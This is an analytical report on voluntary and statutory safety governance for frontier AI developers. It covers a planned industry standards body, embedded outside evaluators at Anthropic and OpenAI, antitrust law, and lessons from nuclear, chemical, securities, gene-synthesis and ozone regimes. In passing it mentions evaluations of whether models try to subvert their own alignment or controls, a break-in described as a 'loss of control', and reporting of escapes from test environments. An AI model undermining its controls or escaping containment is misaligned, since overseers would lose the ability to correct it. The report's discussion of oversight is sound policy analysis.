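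Reports conflict on whether SAFA has since launched. The companies' statements describe a project in preparation, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a target of late 2026 or early 2027, so as of December 2026 it is safest to treat SAFA as a plan. The status of the search for a chief executive is also unclear. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, but 李 cautions that nobody had yet contacted some of the people on the list of candidates.

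The same three companies founded an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, with Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* lists safety research, better evaluations and a public library of good practice among the group's aims. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum gives companies a place to compare methods, but it does not certify models or auditors. SAFA would have to be able to give members unwelcome answers, which may be difficult for a body that depends on them for money.

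A voluntary body would also have a membership problem, because it would begin with the developers that already do the most on safety and leave out some that do less. The three companies planning it ranked highest in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although SAFA's rules could reach them once their models were capable enough. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products.

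Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, sees a different danger in that arrangement and accuses the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His complaint is about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. He does not object to guardrails, and Cohere made both the 2023 and the 2024 commitments. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller companies had a similar grievance in August, when the US government met the largest developers about its rules for frontier models and did not publish them.

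Gomez could be right, because compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a full set of safety tests and audits costs $20 million a year. A developer with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, whereas one with $200 million would spend 10%. If large customers bought only certified models, the small company would have to pay for the tests and audits or lose those customers, even if its model could not do anything dangerous.

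A standards body can avoid most of this harm by applying its expensive tests only to models above a capability threshold. It could also publish its methods, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and give smaller developers, customers and independent scientists votes on the rules. A company that wants to reach the frontier without meeting the threshold's requirements would still object, but its complaint is weaker. Gomez's charge is a fair warning, since SAFA's planners have yet to settle its membership rules.

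### Evaluators inside the companies

A company may also be tempted to break a rule secretly. Suppose that skipping an agreed safety step earns it $30 million a month, and that discovery would cost it $200 million in lost business. If the violation stays hidden for a year, the company gains $360 million and comes out ahead even if it is then caught. If outsiders discover the violation after three months, the company has gained only $90 million and loses money overall. The detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, can therefore matter as much as the penalty.

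Embedded evaluators are meant to shorten that lag. Outsiders currently have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, according to Brundage (2026), a paper on auditing frontier AI. Even in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than their own.

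Anthropic's arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, began in October 2026 and is the most extensive so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes these terms and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication.

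OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are more specialised, and most of the known terms are narrower:

| Evaluator and company | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with ongoing access close to an employee's | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
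| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Limited to that subject | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | Six staff for four months; selected models and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; approved models, documents and researchers | Findings for the company and the public |
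| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Less than METR's own proposal for such assessments | Public reporting planned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Researchers embedded at the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The details on OpenAI's side come from the company, the evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators' accounts include Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

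The restrictions on talking to staff could matter a great deal. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise of "employee-like access".

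Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of them seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

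These criticisms are mostly right about the present terms, but a narrow assessment can still be useful. Apollo will look for evidence on four specific claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their controls during internal use. It can disprove that claim without reading anyone's Slack messages. It is poorly suited to discovering problems that nobody thought to include in its assignment, which often come to light in casual conversations with employees.

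Evaluators can also depend on companies financially. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI supplies Apollo with the tools and compute for its tests. Even an evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for the access it needs to do its work.

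### Whether companies should write their own rules

Dave Karpf, a professor of media and politics, thinks these arrangements are bound to fail without the state. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he discusses Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside large banks. The government requires banks to accept these supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Karpf thinks AI evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

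Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there, but that one who earns a comparable salary from people invested in Anthropic is not independent either.

METR's refusal of payment partly addresses this concern, because Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron, while METR earns none from Anthropic. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, as well as cooling-off periods that make it harder for an evaluator to quickly become an employee. But a company can still end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is Karpf's main point.

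Some of the companies agree with him in principle. OpenAI has written that frontier developers largely set their own rules, and that democratically accountable standards should replace this "fragmented system of private governance". About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also called voluntary commitments insufficient in an open letter in October. They want a registry of serious incidents and an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

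Governments can also obstruct testing. Until 11 October the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Few officials anywhere have recent experience of training a frontier model, so a regulator that refused the companies' help might write poor tests. A sensible division would let companies and outside scientists draft the technical methods, while a public authority decides which tests are compulsory, who may audit and what happens after a failure. Karpf's objection then applies fully to an industry body that makes all of those decisions itself.

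### What competition law allows

The companies also need to know which agreements are legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company acting alone, so Anthropic could delay its own training run without anyone's permission. Once competitors agree, an American court decides how closely to examine the agreement.

Courts condemn some agreements without considering any justification. Lawyers call these per se violations, and the usual examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. The plaintiff has only to prove that the agreement existed. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

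1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for example by making products better or easier to compare.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

If the five main American developers adopted a common test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and published the results, each would still be free to set its prices, choose its research and release its models when it likes. The harm to competition would be small and customers would gain information they can trust, so the companies would probably win an antitrust case at the first or second step.

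They could still lose if they designed the test to hurt a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield a group of steel companies from liability after they packed a standards meeting with supporters, whose votes kept plastic electrical pipe out of a widely used safety code. Developers of open-weight models could bring a similar claim if their models failed a SAFA test for reasons unrelated to danger, so Gomez's objection also has legal weight.

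Suppose the same five companies agree that none of them will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations next year. This looks like a limit on output, so a court might find it illegal without going through the three steps of the rule of reason. If the court did apply them, the companies would argue that slower progress prevents accidents. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

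An agreement to delay an invention can be illegal too. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. AI companies would be more sympathetic because they would be delaying a product that needs safety equipment, rather than the equipment itself, but this doesn't give them a recognised defence.

A checkpoint falls between the two examples. If developers agree not to release a model until it passes a particular security test, the agreement resembles a product standard, although it may delay a release. If they agree to wait 90 days regardless of the results, the agreement looks much more like a limit on output. The law is therefore more likely to allow agreements that slow companies down less.

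A lawsuit could be costly even if the government approved of the agreement, because private plaintiffs who win under the Sherman Act receive three times their losses. The four consumers who sued in September still have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives' praise for the same essay is weak evidence of one. Regular private meetings about the pace of development would give a future plaintiff stronger evidence. METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI creates a smaller risk of the same kind, so METR must not pass one company's plans to the other.

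One of the main ways the companies could reduce the legal risk is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed agreement. The letter is fairly quick to obtain and useful for a joint test, but it does not bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind.

The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Applying it to AI would require President Trump to find that such a threat existed, which would be hard to reconcile with his claim that fear of AI is a hoax.

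Congress could also pass a specific antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for AI could protect companies that jointly limit the pace of development from lawsuits by the government and private plaintiffs. Congress would need to specify which agreements it covered, since a broad exemption might also protect agreements on prices or hiring.

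Amodei wants an exemption of this kind so that companies can coordinate on the pace of AI development, whereas OpenAI thinks they can agree on safety standards without one. Both can be right because they have different agreements in mind. OpenAI's position holds for common tests, incident reports and accredited auditors, which make up most of what SAFA's planners have described, but not for a joint cap on compute or a fixed waiting period. Companies that want those limits without an exemption can ask Congress to impose them on everyone, since American law generally protects joint lobbying and obeying a law is not a private agreement.

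European law is similar. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit production or "technical development", and a pact on pacing would do almost exactly that. Companies can defend an agreement whose benefits reach consumers if its restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. The Commission is more lenient towards technical standards when participation is open, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to adopt the result. A body like SAFA could meet those conditions if it admitted Cohere and Mistral on fair terms.

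### Bills that would make the rules binding

An American statute would remove the antitrust problem and answer much of Karpf's objection. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could not release them without taking part. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million for a full year. A developer might earn that back from a very successful model.

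OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. It would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, concludes that the rule would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that because there are only roughly five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

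The bill Amodei outlined in November goes further than either of these on pace because it includes a waiting period. The accord's four layers would be easier to pass, since six companies have already accepted them and several proposals in Congress contain the same mix of internal controls and outside audits. But writing the accord into law unchanged would preserve its gaps. A useful statute would at least have to define what counts as an adequate control, stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, and require a public summary of the audit findings. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

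In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A judgment against the company could do more to change behaviour than another pledge, though it would come long after the incidents.

### Signs that the rules hold

Each of the accord's six signatories should already be able to name its outside evaluator and its board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI have named evaluators. If the other four have not named theirs by the accord's first anniversary, in September 2027, the accord's easiest requirement will have failed.

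The reports from OpenAI's assessors will be more revealing. Transluce's six weeks should end around the turn of the year, and Apollo's four months around March 2027. Readers can check how many findings OpenAI redacted, how often it declined to confirm what employees said, and whether it invites the same assessors back after a critical report. If access at Anthropic or OpenAI narrows with each renewal, Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen will seem more apt.

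Judging whether companies keep common rules requires evidence from more than one company. SAFA or CAISI could run the same test on models from Google, Meta and xAI and publish the scores against a threshold set in advance. If a company moved its own threshold shortly before a model crossed it, that would show that the threshold did not constrain the company. The most convincing evidence that the rules work would be a company holding back a model for months after it failed a shared test, while a competitor sold something similar.

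## What safety agreements among companies in other industries achieved

No frontier developer has yet held back a model because it failed a shared test. But companies in older industries have followed common safety rules for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, stockbrokers and makers of synthetic DNA formed industry groups, which differ greatly in what a member loses by breaking the rules.

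### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The other American utilities had no part in the accident but all faced the public anger and stricter regulation that followed. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). William Lee, the Duke Power executive who led the effort, later said that the utilities were "all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us", according to the industry newsletter NEI Insight (1999). If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law also makes the owners of every reactor in the country contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor.

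All 22 companies licensed to build or run commercial reactors in the United States belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the industry's federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO's budget is about $110 million, or roughly $5 million per member, and comes mainly from dues. About a third of its technical staff are on loan from the utilities for 18 to 24 months, and some 650 other people from the industry join its teams for short periods each year.

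INPO teams visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review by 18 to 25 experts and a smaller visit. They watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies, observe maintenance and training, and compare what they see with standards that often go beyond federal rules. They then score the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and explain the result to the utility's chief executive. Between visits, INPO's analysts search the plant's operating data for early signs of decline.

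A bad INPO evaluation can raise a utility's insurance rates. If the utility ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) noted that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, and that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility fails to report, and the NRC can order a plant to close.

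The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at constant full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and it is now above 93%. Most plants in 2007 had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and radiation doses and workplace accidents had fallen by a factor of seven. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 account of the industry after Three Mile Island, Rees judged its self-regulation a surprising success.

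The improvement is beyond doubt, but it is unclear how much of it was due to INPO. The figures are INPO's own, and nobody can compare members with non-members because every operator is a member. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and a utility earns more from a reactor that runs without interruption.

INPO's visits also failed to prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. Just before the discovery, the NRC had given the plant its best rating on all 17 indicators. Two sets of inspectors can therefore miss the same problem. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and had every American plant study the case.

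INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential so that employees will speak frankly to its teams about mistakes, but this means outsiders cannot check whether a score was too generous. INPO says that increasingly complex American export controls have also limited the material it shares with its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In polls, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash, who compared several such programmes, found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries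 that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but not by any set amount, so a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but after a decade it had expelled none.

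The best-known test of the programme, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 belonged by 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of a mild solvent. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. They classed a plant as dirty if it released more than predicted, and they counted a company as improving if its plants became cleaner relative to similar plants.

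Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox examined whether companies changed their pace after joining or leaving. There is therefore little reason to think that Responsible Care made companies worse, but King and Lenox found no sign that it made them better.

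Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. The members' figures alone would have made the programme look successful, which is a reason to be careful with INPO's figures too.

In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) names three ways a self-regulation program can go wrong. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members may stop trying once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies outside the program may benefit from the industry's better reputation without meeting its standards (free riding). The heavily polluting companies that joined Responsible Care fit the first pattern, but they also had the most to learn from other members and may have joined for that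 reason.

Two later studies, both published in 2013 by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, tried to correct for the kind of company that joins. One found that Responsible Care plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the programme, which is worse than King and Lenox's result. The other found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas routine emissions do neither, so members may have concentrated on the harm that affected them most. An AI club might do more to prevent break-ins that make the news than to improve what outsiders seldom notice, such as the quality of a company's internal tests.

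The association has since strengthened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme verified by third parties, an association official told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Responsible Care also spread to other countries, but the same name covered weaker obligations in many of them. According to *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian book on private governance, many national associations did not make it a condition of membership.

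### Securities

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for SAFA, has much more power over its members than the chemical association had. Congress authorised self-regulatory bodies for stockbrokers in 1938, after the crash of 1929 destroyed confidence in the market, and FINRA took its present form in a 2007 merger. Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and reviews its rules, fees and disciplinary decisions.

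FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms, with more than 630,000 registered employees. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations with a specific cause. It also uses computers to monitor trading, and it referred 1,729 suspicious cases to the SEC and other authorities. The figures below for earlier years come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

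| Sanction | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Restitution to customers (millions) | $25.2 | $47.0 | $26.2 | $7.5 | $24.0 | $17.1 |

FINRA rarely expels a firm, but it bars about 200 people a year from the securities business. None of the proposals for AI includes a comparable penalty for individuals, although an executive may fear a personal ban more than a fine that shareholders pay. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025. To avoid the temptation to fine firms for revenue, it leaves fines out of its budget projections and spends the money only on purposes such as better surveillance systems and investor education, according to its *Report on Use of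 2025 Fine Monies*.

Critics disagree about whether FINRA is too harsh or too soft. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland found that disciplinary actions fell 22% in 2025, to 431, while total sanctions rose 77%, to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*). Fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard for misconduct, and we can't tell which from the counts. Executives of small firms complain that FINRA pursues them because they lack the resources to fight back (InvestmentNews, *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*, 2026). Gomez has similar fears about an AI standards body.

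The best evidence on brokers' conduct comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, which found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry again within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Powerful sanctions accomplish little if an industry body applies them only to the worst cases. The study does not show how advisers would have behaved without FINRA, and nobody has a good comparison group for measuring this.

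FINRA's power to expel firms has also faced a constitutional challenge. In 2024, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body with the power to keep a company off the market would face the same objection, so its planners would be wise to include government review from the start.

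### Gene synthesis

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialised companies, and a malicious customer could try to order part of a dangerous virus. Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to guard against this. The American government was drafting voluntary guidance on the subject at the time, but no disaster had prompted the companies to act. Members agree to compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms, to check who the customer is, and to have an expert review anything suspicious.

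The consortium's members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to an old estimate of their own. They have included two Chinese companies, BGI of Shenzhen and GenScript, a founding member that started in New Jersey and has its main factories in Nanjing. Both accepted the same screening protocol as their American competitors without a treaty or a change in China's political system. But the protocol required little of the Chinese government and did not slow any company's research.

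Screening puts members at a disadvantage that grows as DNA becomes cheaper. Suppose the software and expert reviews cost a company an average of $10 per order. That adds 2% to the cost of a $500 gene but 20% to the cost of a $50 one. A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster, and it also gets the customers members turn away, who are the people screening is meant to stop.

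A member that stopped screening would risk losing its membership and the customers who insist on a careful supplier, but in most countries it could legally keep selling. In 2024 the American government tried to give suppliers a stronger reason to screen by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from those that did. President Trump ordered a revision of those rules in May 2025. A purchasing rule like this can affect foreign suppliers who want American customers, much as the EU's AI Act affects foreign developers.

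Nobody has published a good measurement of how many dangerous orders the consortium has stopped, and the available tests have had mixed results. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. This result somewhat overstates the failure, because the customer was a genuine biosecurity organisation and the sales were legal. Having a network helped when researchers at Microsoft found that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. They worked with suppliers on a fix that was in use before they published the problem in 2025.

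### Why some clubs have more power than others

| Club | How one failure hurts the others | What a violator can lose | Public regulator | Companies outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Public distrust, stricter rules, a share of the damages | Cheap insurance, membership and, through the NRC, permission to operate | NRC, which licenses every plant | No American operators |
| Responsible Care | Public distrust, stricter rules | Membership, though nobody had by 2000 | Environmental regulators enforce the law but not the codes | About two thirds of American chemical plants in the 1990s |
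| FINRA | Investors lose confidence in brokers | Money, or the right to do business | SEC, which supervises FINRA itself | Almost no firms that serve the public |
| Gene synthesis consortium | Stricter rules after a misuse | Membership and some customers | Weak, and different in each country | About a fifth of world capacity |

Sharing a reputation led companies to form these clubs, but it doesn't explain how well the clubs worked, since chemical companies worried about their common image as much as nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect an image by changing what people think instead of what its members do.

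The larger difference is that INPO has a government regulator, the NRC, behind it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which inspected each time and ordered one shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO does not need to punish a utility itself if it can bring in the NRC. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill drew a similar lesson, recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling as a supplement to strong government regulation, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

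King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes also have impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. Competition also matters. Most of the utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a plant manager could share a useful lesson with another utility without losing customers to it. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors, especially since INPO had nearly all of them.

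### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The five main American developers of frontier AI are a small enough group to monitor one another more easily than INPO's 22 members could, and far more easily than FINRA's 3,200. The Frontier Model Forum and the meetings promised in the White House Accord also give them the beginnings of a forum. Impartial checks have started at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not on common terms or across the industry.

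AI developers' reputations are less closely linked than those of the nuclear utilities were. The Hugging Face break-in brought calls for regulation of every developer, but customers can tell the companies apart. After an accident at OpenAI, a business can move its work to Anthropic or Google, whereas a household in 1979 could not switch to a different nuclear utility. A developer may therefore gain from a rival's failure, unless it is bad enough for the government to shut down every developer.

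Congress could align the companies' interests by copying the nuclear industry's shared liability. It could require each of the five developers to pay a tenth of any damage another caused beyond its insurance coverage. If an OpenAI model caused $10 billion of uninsured damage, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would each owe $1 billion. They would have a financial reason to demand inspections of OpenAI, and insurers could charge more to companies that did badly in them. This would give every developer a stake in preventing ordinary accidents, but it would work poorly for a catastrophe that bankrupted the whole industry.

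The White House Accord sets no penalties, so frontier AI does not meet the condition on sanctions. FINRA's authority comes from federal law. Without a similar law, SAFA would start out closer to Responsible Care in 1990. Its members would help write the codes, and it would have no proven way to punish a company that ignored them.

European and Californian law provide some of the government power that such a club needs, but CAISI cannot order an American company to withhold a model. The White House has also made the threat of regulation less believable by telling the companies to agree among themselves first. If Congress gave CAISI the power to stop a release on the basis of a test, evaluators could go to CAISI with their evidence, as INPO has gone to the NRC.

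The companies also lack common measures of success. INPO can count automatic shutdowns, and King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made members and non-members report the same chemicals. Every large developer could usefully start by reporting escapes from test environments, failures of monitoring and successful misuse in the same categories, along with how heavily its models were used. Otherwise a company would look more dangerous just because it had more customers. The details could stay confidential, as INPO's do, while a regulator published the totals.

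Companies outside a safety agreement are a bigger problem in frontier AI than in any of the older industries with such agreements, except gene synthesis. A nuclear utility cannot operate without a licence, and a broker cannot easily serve the public without joining FINRA. But a customer refused by an American AI company can turn to a Chinese model, often by downloading it. A DNA supplier outside the agreement still has to make and ship each order, so a government can regulate the sale. Once a developer has published a model's weights, there are no orders to screen. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to persuade the developers of dangerous open-weight models to follow its rules before publishing, and the leading developers of such models are in China.

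## How agreements among governments and operators took in states with other political systems

The closest comparisons for AI are the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the World Association of Nuclear Operators. None of them required a country to become a democracy before joining. The first two began mainly among Western countries and later admitted China, and the Soviet Union helped to found the last two during the Cold War.

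### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Most of the signatories were rich democracies, and the treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999. The Soviet Union signed that December. As a concession to its planned economy, the treaty let a country that was already building CFC plants under its national plan count their future output in the level from which it had to cut.

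China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. Both wanted to bring cheap refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households, and rich countries had released most of the CFCs. The treaty used trade to put pressure on countries that had not joined. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1 January 1990. Its original wording also provided for a similar ban on listed products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing export sales of refrigerators as well as chemicals.

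Members also offered developing countries more time and money. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, but developing countries had until 2010. In 1990 the members created a fund to help them pay for the change, with $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. Every country now belongs to the treaty.

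Each government reports its own production and trade to the treaty's secretariat every year. When a country misses a target, a ten-member committee usually tries to help it catch up before anyone discusses penalties. This suits governments that report honestly and need help, but the reports omit any output that a factory hides from its own government.

### How scientists found the banned CFC-11

According to official reports, production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but scientists expected the amount in the air to keep falling, and to fall faster as the leaks shrank.

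Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed. The concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so this suggested new emissions in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, but only after 2012.

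Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), or about a quarter. Changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the increase. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the foam would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The most plausible cause was unreported new production.

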